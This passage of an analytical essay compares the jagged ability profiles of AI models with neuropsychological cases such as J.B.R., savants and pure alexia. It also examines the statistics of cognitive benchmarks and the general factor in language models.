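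A much wider gap comes from a person with no brain injury. *Deficits in visuo-spatial but not in topographical memory during pregnancy* reports tests of an expert military pilot during and after her pregnancy. In one task, she had to learn a sequence of taps on small blocks. In the other, she had to learn a sequence by walking it on a similar layout on the floor. Compared with other women pilots, she scored −4.56 on the blocks and +1.25 on the floor, a gap of 5.81.

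If two tests correlate at 0.25, about 1 healthy person in 500,000 would have a gap that wide between them. This estimate is very rough because it assumes a bell curve and the comparison group was small. The widest gap among Schretlen and colleagues' healthy adults was slightly larger, at 6.1 standard deviations, but it was between the highest and lowest of 32 scores, while the pilot's is between two versions of much the same task.

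Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli's *The Mind of a Savant* (1995) describes Christopher, a savant who could use more than fifteen languages but could not live independently. His nonverbal IQ scores ranged from 42 to 76, depending on the test. He scored 121 on an English vocabulary test with the same scale (an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15).

| Person | Highest z-score | Lowest z-score | Gap |
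|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R., seven parts of an IQ test | +1.7 | −1.0 | 2.7 |
| Christopher, vocabulary and nonverbal IQ | +1.4 | −1.6 to −3.9 | 3.0 to 5.3 |
| The pilot, two memory tasks | +1.25 | −4.56 | 5.8 |

A healthy person's scores on two tests typically differ by about 1 standard deviation. The gaps in the cases above are mostly due to very low scores, and none of these people's best scores reaches 2 standard deviations above average. Christopher's vocabulary score puts him in about the top 8% of people. His range of languages was far rarer, but there are no norms for it.

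### Deficits that are wider than they look

Many of the well-known patients had other impairments too, although these cases are often described as a single ability missing from an otherwise healthy mind. J.B.R., a herpes patient, had an average IQ, but he also had severe amnesia and didn't know where he was or the date. Two of the other herpes patients had verbal IQs of 70. The best example of an isolated loss may be the stroke patient in *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction*, who consistently failed to name fruits and vegetables but performed normally on a large set of other language tests.

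In pure alexia, another well-known example, an injury to the left side of the brain badly damages reading but largely spares writing and speech. According to *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect*, patients often can't recognise words they wrote a few minutes earlier. Many learn to cope by working out each word one letter at a time.

Counting errors can miss this problem. In *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a patient called AH named all 24 digits and 152 of 156 letters. She also read 154 of 160 words correctly, which looks close to normal, but she took longer to read longer words. *Clinical TVA-based studies* reviews an experiment with four other patients. Healthy people recognised three-letter words better than single letters, but none of the patients did, and two were significantly worse with words.

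The damage also extends beyond reading. *Don't words come easy?* calls the disorder "seemingly selective" because patients also process digits more slowly than healthy people. AH's perfect score on digits doesn't contradict this, since it counts only her errors, not how long she took.

Face blindness is a less convincing example of a dissociation under the stricter criterion. People with the developmental form have great difficulty recognising faces, without any known brain injury. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* looked for people who had this problem but were normal with objects. Two participants had normal scores for matching houses, recognising objects and remembering cars, which would have counted as a dissociation under the older rules. But when the researchers tested the gaps between face and object scores, they found no dissociation.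 Problems with faces and problems with objects tended to occur together.

Larger gaps can appear within face recognition. *Globally famous, locally recognized* (2026) compared people's scores on tests of famous faces and newly learned ones. One person did so much worse with the famous faces that only about 3 people in 10,000 would show a larger gap in that direction. But someone who never watches films may do badly on a test of famous faces because they haven't seen those faces before.

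### Savants and what they can do

A savant skill is an outstanding ability in a person with a marked disability in other areas. The story closest to the contrast in AI is in Oliver Sacks's 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. Sacks describes twins who could not do simple arithmetic reliably but exchanged prime numbers for fun, eventually ones with twenty digits. If this is true, they had a mathematical ability beyond that of any trained person. But Sacks had no way to check the longest numbers, and no controlled test ever confirmed the skill, so we shouldn't rely on the story.

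Reports of skills that appear after an injury have a similar weakness. Treffert (2014) lists several, including an eight-year-old who began to calculate calendar dates after surgeons removed the left half of the brain. Without a test from before the operation, it is hard to know how much of the skill was new. Families can miss such skills. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes an autistic man, FC, who named the correct weekday for 18 of 20 dates and whose parents had not known he could do it.

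Families can also overestimate a child's skills. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* summarises a 2023 study in which 53% of parents reported that their autistic child had at least one exceptional skill. Teachers reported one for 21% of the children, and a clinical psychologist's assessments found one in 29%.

Estimates also depend on how a strength is defined. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* compares several studies, one of which counted any reading or maths score that differed greatly from the person's general ability and reported a rate of 72.7%. By that definition, an average score can count as a special strength if the person's other scores are low enough.

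Calendar calculation, which means naming the weekday of a given date, is probably the best-tested savant skill, and it can be done with simple arithmetic. For 6 November 1974, the calculation adds the day (6), the last two digits of the year (74), a quarter of that number rounded down (18) and a fixed number for November (3). The total is 101, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and counting from Sunday as 0, 3 is Wednesday. Someone who knows the twelve month numbers can do this for any date in the 1900s, with a small adjustment for January and February in leap years.

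Ordinary people can learn to work out the weekday for a given date. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, volunteers without autism reached about 75% accuracy after 35 minutes of training, and the savants in the experiment were no more accurate. Some people without a disability become extremely good at it. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes YV, a sociable man with a postgraduate education in mathematics and computer science, who can give up to 93 correct weekdays in a minute. YV also scored 157 on a reasoning test with an average of 98.4. If the standard deviation is the usual 15 points, his score is 3.9 standard deviations above average. The paper gives the figure as 15 standard deviations, which must be a slip.

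It is less clear whether the best savants are better than the best trained people. The education magazine Tes reports that the psychologist Richard Cowan tested a professor and several savants on dates as late as the year 820,000. The professor matched the best of the savants, and Cowan concluded that his skills equalled or exceeded theirs, although he had trouble naming years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, which the abler savants found easy. But the British Psychological Society describes a contest in which three autistic savants beat three other calendar calculators, whom the researchers had found through a Swiss television show. The contest was small, and YV did not take part.

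### Do AI profiles look like these?

J.B.R.'s loss seems to have a recognisable boundary, in that it covers living things and food. Warrington and Shallice tested this by asking him to define 12 words in each of 26 categories. He defined 10 of the 12 in seven categories, including clothing, furniture and vehicles, and none of the flowers, fruits, trees or vegetables. Statistically, the categories fell into two separate groups, but these didn't quite match the boundary. J.B.R. defined 10 body parts and 6 animals, but only 2 musical instruments and 1 precious stone. The healthy man tested for comparison defined all 12 instruments and 8 of the stones.

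Some AI failures have boundaries that are about as easy to describe. The models in Wu and colleagues' study failed when a request took something impossible for granted. *Integrating intention and context* (Baez, Rattazzi and colleagues, 2012) reports a loose human parallel in 15 adults with a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome, who completed a range of social tasks. As a group, they had trouble when they had to work out the social meaning from context, and did better when the information was explicit or they could apply an abstract rule. Individuals varied a good deal, which the group average would hide. I don't think the errors have the same cause in people and models, but a boundary between what is explicit and what is left to context could describe both.

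Stability is a more promising difference between human and AI unevenness. When J.B.R. tried to identify the same 40 pictures twice in one day, he tended to get the same ones right and wrong both times. The agreement was 0.61 on a measure that can't go above 0.71. The overall pattern also lasted. In February 1983, he correctly matched a spoken word to one of five pictures 98% of the time for objects, but only 67% for animals and 60% for foods. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered the car-wash question correctly until researchers put its instructions inside a long prompt, and then it never did.

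However, J.B.R. and S.B.Y. were much less consistent when the form of the question changed. Whether J.B.R. could identify an object from its picture was only weakly related to whether he could define its name. The agreement was 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. For S.B.Y. it was usually lower, though it once reached 0.49. Similarly, people with pure alexia can write a word and then not recognise it. So human failures can also depend on the form of the task. But the changes that affected these patients were large, such as from a picture to a spoken word, whereas the text around Claude's instructions had nothing to do with car washes.

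These cases differ from AI most in their strengths. Nobody in them combines an ability beyond that of every other person with failures on trivial tasks. Trained people can also do calendar calculation. Christopher learned vocabulary and word forms very quickly, but the grammar of his other languages stayed close to English. Even Treffert's highest category of savant is for skills that would make someone without a disability a "prodigy" or "genius", which is still a comparison with other people. By contrast, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Claude and Alpöge did in November 2026, although Alpöge guided much of that work.

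That may be partly a matter of luck. Strokes and infections can affect anyone, including the best mathematician in the world. If that person lost the ability to read or to recognise animals but could still prove new theorems, their profile would be quite like the one people find so odd in AI. Such a case seems possible, though very rare, because the patients show that this sort of loss can leave a good deal of ability intact.

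### How much can extreme cases show?

These people are in the literature because somebody noticed something unusual about them. Warrington and Shallice chose their four patients because clinicians had already seen that they had more trouble with living things. Researchers rarely write papers about patients who are mildly bad at everything. Similarly, people share a chatbot's silliest answers rather than its many ordinary correct ones, and Wu and colleagues kept the questions that made models fail.

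Testing a whole series of patients gives a better idea of how common these gaps are. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying action tool knowledge tasks* reports results for 60 stroke patients on two tasks about using tools. By Crawford and Garthwaite's test of the gap between tasks, 21 patients had a dissociation. If the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 20, we would expect about three by chance, so abnormal gaps are fairly common after a stroke. But 19 of the 21 were worse at the same task, and only two showed the opposite pattern. Someone reading a journal article about one patient with each pattern would learn of a double dissociation but not of this imbalance.

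One well-tested person, however unusual, is enough to refute the claim that no human mind has ever been uneven in a certain way. J.B.R. and S.B.Y., for example, refute the claim that nobody of average intelligence fails at trivial tasks. But selected cases can't show that people in general are as uneven as AI models. A typical person is nothing like J.B.R., whereas all twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested often fell for the traps.

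Not everyone agrees that savants are exceptions. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Joseph Straus argues that savant skills belong to the normal variation in human ability and that we shouldn't treat them as a medical curiosity. They add that many autistic people dislike the label "savant", partly because of the old stereotype that autistic people are savants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare savants with AI systems, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots "savant" systems. In their view, both seem strange only because we are used to the typical human pattern.

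The evidence on calendar calculation mostly supports Straus. People with and without disabilities can do it, and their skill ranges from that of a volunteer with half an hour of practice to that of YV, who could calculate 93 dates a minute. His view doesn't extend as easily to J.B.R., who lost his knowledge of animals to an infection. Studies of healthy adults usually exclude people with a neurological or psychiatric condition, so their norms leave out many savants. If savants are part of normal variation, the normal human range is wider than those norms suggest, and a model has to be more uneven to fall outside it.

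## What do AI systems show on clinical and cognitive tests that people also take?

Much of what we know about patients like J.B.R. comes from tests that healthy people also take. Researchers have now given many such tests to AI models, and the scores can show whether the models' strengths and weaknesses form a pattern that has never been seen in a person.

The broadest comparison, published in 2025, covers vision. Two researchers gave 51 visual tests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are vision-language models, meaning they take in both images and text. Of the tests, 29 come from sets that clinicians use to examine patients, and 22 come from experimental psychology. The tasks include judging whether two lines have the same length or slant, choosing which of two shapes matches a third, and identifying what a drawing shows. The researchers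 took healthy people's scores from published norms for 24 tests and tested 60 people online for the other 27.

Clinicians usually call a score impaired when it is more than 2 standard deviations below the average for healthy people. GPT-4o and Claude each scored that low on 18 of the 50 tests with a known standard deviation, and Gemini did on 16. If scores followed a bell curve, a healthy person would score that low on about one of the 50.

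GPT-4o and Claude each scored more than 2 standard deviations above the human average on only one test, and Gemini did so on two. This may understate the models' strengths, because an easy test limits how far above average a model can score, just as the maximum score limited Gemini's z-scores in the maths contest.

The models did worst on tests that people find simple, such as comparing the slant of lines or matching shapes drawn in different styles. They slightly outperformed people at recognising objects. But most of the recognition tests asked for a name and most of the simpler ones asked for a comparison, so the models might just be better at naming than at comparing. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the models named letters and simple shapes as well as people did when these were side by side, but much less well when they overlapped.

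Some individual deficits are uncertain. One set of tests has only five questions per test, so a model that is right 80% of the time would get three or fewer right in about a quarter of attempts. The overall pattern is more reliable because it comes from 1,586 images.

The three models had much the same strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 between their results across the tests. Part of this agreement may come from the tests, since some are easier to guess than others. The researchers suspect that it also comes from training. Models learn from images with captions, and captions usually name the things in a picture without comparing the lengths of its lines. By contrast, the most uneven adults in Buczylowska and Petermann's study differed from one another in where they scored best and worst.

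### How far the profile resembles visual agnosia

People with visual agnosia can't recognise what they see, even though their eyes work. In one form, they can't perceive a shape well enough to copy or match it. In another, they can copy a drawing of a key well but can't say what it is. The models are closer to the reverse of the second form, because they can name the key but have trouble matching shapes.

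A related disorder, simultanagnosia, resembles the models' profile more closely. People who have it, usually after damage to both sides of the brain, can recognise one object but can't take in several at once. They have trouble counting objects or separating overlapping drawings. The researchers suggest that the models may have a similar problem, mixing up the features of different objects when they have to keep track of several.

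Unlike vision-language models, which are good at interpreting documents, tables and charts, people with simultanagnosia often struggle to read a line of text or make sense of a busy scene. Parts of the models' profile do occur in people. For example, damage to the right side of the brain can leave someone poor at judging the slant of lines but still able to read and name ordinary objects. It is much less clear that anyone has ever had the whole profile, with fluent chart reading and excellent object naming alongside trouble with slant, size, overlap and hidden shapes.

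### Do newer models still have these weaknesses?

The three models date from 2024, and the evidence about their successors comes from other tests of simple vision. *BabyVision* (2026) covers abilities that children develop before they can talk, such as visual tracking and telling fine details apart. People scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, is a harder test for models. Some of its 85 questions require counting the regions or connected parts in a drawing. GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 answered three (3.5%). Three people who took the same test scored between 94.1% and 97.6%.

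Claude Fable 5 does much better at a visual task that people find difficult. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on the same 210 portraits that people had judged in an earlier study. No model beat young adults in June 2026, but in July Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the average for adults in their twenties and thirties. So Fable 5 is better than a typical young adult at spotting a fake face and far worse than all three people at counting and similar tasks. Different people took the two tests, but a person with both results would be very unusual.

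Models still struggled with counting in November. It was their weakest ability in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra. They averaged 16.0% on it, even with three attempts at each question. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. But models have improved on some visual puzzles. In *VRIQ* (2026), three leading models from 2026 averaged 53.1%, against 26.8% for 17 others.

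### Remembering and using information

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three well-known tests for ten models in a benchmark called NeuroCognition. Its comparison with people is unusually direct because 11 volunteers took two of the tests under the same conditions as the models.

One of these, a test of spatial working memory, uses a set of boxes with a token hidden in one of them. The player opens boxes one at a time. When the player finds the token, it moves to a box that has not held it before, and the test continues until every box has had its turn. Opening a box that can't contain the token is an avoidable error. The score is:

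score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, four of them avoidable errors, scores 1 × (1 − 4/40) = 0.90.

People averaged 0.900 when they had to remember their moves and 0.981 when they could see a list of them. All the participants blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened. The models always had the list, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared only as a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 when the researchers added text, though the text contained nothing new about the state of the game.

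Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering information, whereas models struggle to use what they already have. GPT-5's problem seems narrower. With text, it did about as well as people who had the list, so it could use information given in words, but it had more trouble getting the information from a picture. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) found a similar gap when Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 had to read grids. They scored 34 to 54 points lower when the grids were marked with filled squares instead of text symbols.

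The types of error don't show whether the models lost track of the game or misread the picture. When the stronger models made errors, they more often chose boxes they should have ruled out. Haznitrama and colleagues count these choices as failures to keep track of the game, but a model that misread the picture could make the same mistake.

On the matrices test, people did better with pictures than with text, while the models generally did worse with pictures. Each problem is a grid of nine cells with one missing, and solving it means working out the rules that determine the missing cell. People in an earlier study got 81.4% right when the cells contained shapes. Nine volunteers took a version with strings of letters, digits and symbols, and averaged 43.0% with multiple-choice answers and 44.4% when they had to write their own. GPT-5 scored 54.0% and 60.5% on the text version in the same two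 formats.

In the card-sorting test, the player matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning after five correct answers in a row. Models came closest to people on this test. When weaker models failed on the picture version, they had usually found the right rule but then stopped following it or went back to one already shown to be wrong. Clinicians look for the second error, called perseveration, in people with frontal lobe damage, so it has a well-known human counterpart.

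### Do models find the same things hard?

Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were difficult for models and people. Two people's results typically had a correlation of 0.787. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar correlations, 0.72 and 0.79, while those of the other eight models were close to zero or negative. Taken at face value, these results mean that only the best two models had a human pattern of difficulty.

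The result for the best two is weaker than it looks. The correlation appears to cover ten versions, six of the box test and four of the card test. People averaged higher on every box version than on any card version, largely because of the scoring. A perfect player scores 1 on the box test but usually loses points on the card test while working out each new rule.

Suppose a model also does better on every box version than on any card version, but has a random order of difficulty within each test. We can calculate its average correlation with people by ranking the versions from 1 to 10. The four card versions have an average rank of 2.5 and the six box versions 7.5, while the overall average is 5.5:

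average correlation = (4 × 3² + 6 × 2²) / 82.5 = 60 / 82.5 ≈ 0.73

The 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the ranks 1 to 10 from their average. GPT-5's 0.72 is almost the same as the result, so its scores may match people's only in being higher on the box test. Much of the agreement between people could also come from this difference between the tests. Comparing the order of difficulty within each test would be a better check, though four or six versions are very few for that.

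Performance also varied between identical attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs. A clinician who saw this in a patient would want to repeat the test before calling the result a deficit.

### What the range in AwarenessBench measures

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 abilities, such as judging one's own confidence, understanding other people's beliefs and planning. They gave the full test to 18 models and a shorter, 153-question version to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. The average range of scores was 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models, which they take as evidence that human performance is much more stable.

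The 9.44 must be the gap between the highest and lowest of the three group averages on each ability, averaged over all the abilities. The 45.27 is the corresponding gap between the best and worst of the 18 models. These figures can't be the gap between a typical person's best and worst abilities. The engineers averaged 66.7 overall, so they must have scored 66.7 or less on at least one ability, and they scored 100 on two others. Their own best and worst abilities were therefore at least 33 points apart.

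Group averages hide most of the differences between individuals. If people's scores have a standard deviation of s, the averages of groups of 12 have a standard deviation of only s/√12, or about 0.29s. There are also just three groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest of three values is usually smaller than the gap for 18. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected ranges are:

| | Expected range |
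|---|---|
| 18 individual models | 3.64 × s |
| 3 averages of 12 people | 1.69 × s/√12 ≈ 0.49 × s |

If individual people varied as much as individual models, we would expect the models' range to be about 7.4 times as wide as the human range. It is actually 4.8 times as wide. This doesn't show that people vary more than models, because the groups probably differ in ability as well as by chance, which would widen the human range. But it gives no good reason to think people vary less than models. The comparison also doesn't measure how uneven any single person or model is.

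We can learn more about the pattern of abilities by comparing averages. Li and colleagues found that even the lowest-scoring human group was ahead of the median model by 18.1% in metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and by 50.6% in self-awareness. However, the human self-awareness score came from only two abilities. For one of these, recognising one's own writing, Li and colleagues fixed the human score at 100 because all three people in a pilot had got everything right.

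The paper's account of the models' strengths is also hard to follow. It reports that the median model beat the best human group by 26.9% in social awareness, but elsewhere that the median model beat people on only one ability, a non-social one. A human lead in self-awareness and a model lead in social awareness would be a striking contrast, but neither figure is reliable enough to establish it.

### Understanding other minds

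Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned psychologists' tests of this ability into 46 kinds of multiple-choice question for *CogToM* and gave them to 22 models. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on questions about whether someone knows about something they have or haven't seen. Children usually master the second skill first. It would be very strange for an adult to understand hidden emotions but often fail to see that someone who has looked in a box knows what is inside.

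CogToM's human baseline is how often two trained graduate students chose the same answer while checking the questions. They agreed on all the questions about what another person can see, while the models averaged below 30%. Agreement shows that a question is clear to well-prepared people, but not how someone seeing the test for the first time would score. GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the stories, which the researchers then revised, so its own score is harder to interpret.

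In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments that psychologists had already run on people and repeated them with 50 models. They measured how closely a model's average answers matched people's, whether or not there was a right answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.59 for experiments in text and 0.43 for video, while two halves of the human sample matched each other at above 0.9. A model could differ from people without being worse, because many of the experiments ask questions with no agreed answer, such as how much someone deserves blame.

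Only 11 of the experiments had accuracy figures. People averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few experiments, a real difference of several points could go undetected. Even within a single topic, Gemini's answers could follow people's almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

### What small samples can and cannot rule out

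A small human sample can show a large difference between averages, but it is much weaker evidence that no person has ever had a certain pattern, because a few volunteers are unlikely to include anyone unusual.

If a fraction p of people have a pattern, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the p at which this chance is 5%. Any rarer pattern could easily be absent from the sample.

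| Human sample | Number of people | A pattern could be this common and still be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and similar visual tasks | 3 | 63% |
| Matrices in text | 9 | 28% |
| Boxes and card sorting | 11 | 24% |
| AwarenessBench | 36 | 8% |
| Online part of the 51 visual tests | 60 | 5% |

Even the largest of these samples could miss something found in one person in 20, and J.B.R.'s condition is far rarer. Like the earlier studies of healthy adults, these studies left out some of the people most likely to have an unusual profile. NeuroCognition recruited healthy adults, the online vision tests excluded people with eye disease, and Li and colleagues excluded people whose mental abilities were declining.

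Psychologists validated these tests only on people, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. A low score on a test of line slant is informative to a clinician because patients with that score often have related problems, such as trouble copying a drawing or finding their way. The same score in a model doesn't imply those problems. GPT-4o met the clinical definition of impairment on 18 tests but could name objects about as well as a healthy adult.

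A high score can also be misleading. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found that GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 models and Gemini 3 Pro could solve problems that psychologists thought people needed mental imagery to solve. The paper attributes this to reasoning in propositions, or statements. So a test of mental imagery in people may instead measure verbal reasoning in a model. Similarly, the box test mainly measures memory in people, but a model with a list of its moves doesn't need to remember them.

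A researcher who concludes from a test score that an AI system lacks a faculty, such as working memory or self-awareness, is assuming that the test works the same way for AI systems as for people. That assumption matters less if we only want to know who can do what. Claude Fable 5 can spot fake portraits but can't reliably count regions in a drawing, whatever the two tests measure.

None of these comparisons included patients, even though clinicians use many of the 51 visual tests to examine them. A much better test of whether the models' pattern is new would be to give all 51 tests, along with some charts and documents, to people with simultanagnosia or damage to the right side of the brain. If even one patient named objects and read charts easily but failed most of the tests that the models failed, that would show the pattern isn't new.

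## Do abilities hang together in AI systems as they do in people?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this tendency looks at least as strong among models as among people. Models can show this tendency and still have uneven abilities.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test usually do better than average on very different ones. Scores on ability tests therefore all correlate positively across individuals, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The average of 0.25 for the German tests of executive function was unusually low.

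The general factor is, in effect, one overall score for each person, chosen to account for as much as possible of what a set of tests has in common. In people, it accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. The rest comes from chance and narrower abilities, such as memory for words. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, the general factor would account for a share r of the variance, which is why its share in people is so similar to the average correlation between tests.

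### The general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same thing in language models. They took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591 of 3,862 models. The 12 tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, European history and clinical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

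Later studies found even larger shares. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% across 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest maths, coding and graduate-level science.

The 90% isn't directly comparable with the human 40 to 50%. Krakauer used principal component analysis, a related method that gives higher figures when there are few tests. If p tests all have the same correlation r, the share is:

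share = r + (1 − r) / p

Five unrelated tests would still give 20%. Five human tests with a correlation of 0.47 would give 0.47 + 0.53/5, or about 58%, so the fair comparison is between 90% and 58%.

More varied benchmarks produce a weaker general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes tests of understanding videos and operating a computer, and its main component captures only about half the variance. "Claudiness" is a much smaller second component that mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models are better at long tasks with tools than their overall level would suggest, but worse at vision and advanced maths. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to two more are distinguishable from chance. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes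 such disagreements to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

These correlations also affect how uneven a model looks beside other models. Expected dispersion is √(1 − average correlation), which gives 0.52 for models, with a correlation of 0.73, and 0.73 for people, with a correlation of 0.47. So a typical model is less uneven relative to other models than a typical person is relative to other people.

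### Perfect correlation with a shared weakness

The invented z-scores below, which are relative to healthy adults, show how models can be so consistent among themselves and still look jagged to us.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Contest maths | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Everyday plans | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

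Model B is half a standard deviation better than Model A on every task, and Model C is better than Model B by the same amount. Scores on any two tasks therefore have a correlation of 1 across the three models, and the general factor accounts for all the variance. But every model has a jaggedness index of 1.47, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and even Model C is worse at everyday plans than about 84% of adults.

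The correlation doesn't show the shared weakness because we first subtract each task's average across the models, which removes anything they all have in common. The three vision models in the previous section are a real example of a shared profile, with much the same strengths and weaknesses.

A strong general factor is evidence that AI abilities are related to one another, but not that they resemble ours. Melanie Mitchell's contrast, in which one skill predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, seems wrong for whole benchmarks. However, her evidence concerned different wordings of the same problem, and benchmark averages can't show whether a system that solves one wording will solve another.

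The same difficulty appears when researchers put people and models on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, does this with nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Many models do the opposite, and "one index cannot produce both of these orderings", so the lab fitted four separate skills. One dimension clearly cannot fit the data, but the number four is less certain, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and repeated runs produced different skills until the lab added further assumptions.

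### Why the correlations may be too high

Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with running speed, because older children are better at both. Release dates have a similar effect on AI models. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmark scores.

Krakauer estimated this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model lay above or below the line. The main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

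Differences in model size also explain some of the correlation between abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of reasoning problem. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The lower figure is within the range found in people, although a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations after the adjustment.

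Kearns sees a general factor that mostly tracks size as a problem, because size is a design choice, not an ability. But size may also cause general ability. If more schooling made people better at everything, controlling for schooling would lower the correlations between their abilities, but the original correlations would still be real. The better figure is 0.64 for describing the models that exist and 0.48 for describing models of equal size.

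The tests themselves also differ. Chance errors weaken correlations, and they affect people's scores more than models'. If two tests have the same reliability, meaning the share of their variance that isn't due to chance, then:

observed correlation = correlation without chance errors × reliability

Ilić and Gignac give a typical reliability of 0.97 for the models' tests and suggest that the reliability of parts of a human IQ test is closer to 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. They also note that their tests were all verbal or mathematical and that none measured spatial ability. In people, the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate with each other at about 0.55 to 0.60, more strongly than mental tests do in general.

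Ilić and Gignac consider these explanations one at a time and find that neither accounts for the whole gap between people and models. The two together may account for it. Dividing the middle of the human verbal range by a reliability of 0.775 gives 0.74, and dividing the models' 0.73 by 0.97 gives 0.75. With the higher reliability of 0.88 from the IQ test's manual, the human figure is 0.65. This rough correction suggests that the general factor in models may be no stronger than in people who take similar tests.

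### One ability or many improvements at once?

Even an accurate correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show what causes it. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Both could make scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" one, developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all.

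Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Some think the general factor reflects something real in the brain, such as processing speed. Others follow Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that tests would correlate if each drew on many small processes and any two tests shared some of them. On that view, the general factor is a useful summary but doesn't cause anything.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't prepared them for. The picture version of the matrices test in Haznitrama and colleagues' study is fairly close to this. Models' scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with their average on general benchmarks, while the study's three tests combined correlated at 0.86. This is some evidence for the contingent view, but the study had only ten models, so a true correlation as high as 0.6 could still come out as 0.09.

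### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. The share fell to 80% for the next seven models and to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length or use tools.

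The 64% figure comes from only four models. A rough calculation shows that even four unrelated benchmarks would give about 60% on average with so few models, because chance patterns are common. Krakauer accepts that the 64% figure is only descriptive.

The evidence is better for five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. By the formula above, the average correlation fell from about 0.90 to 0.71. Chance could still explain that drop. With seven models, a single correlation that is really 0.90 can easily be measured as anything from 0.46 to 0.98, and averaging ten correlations narrows that range only a little because they come from the same models. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%. When most models score close to full marks on a benchmark, the small remaining differences are due more to chance, which weakens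 correlations even if no model has specialised.

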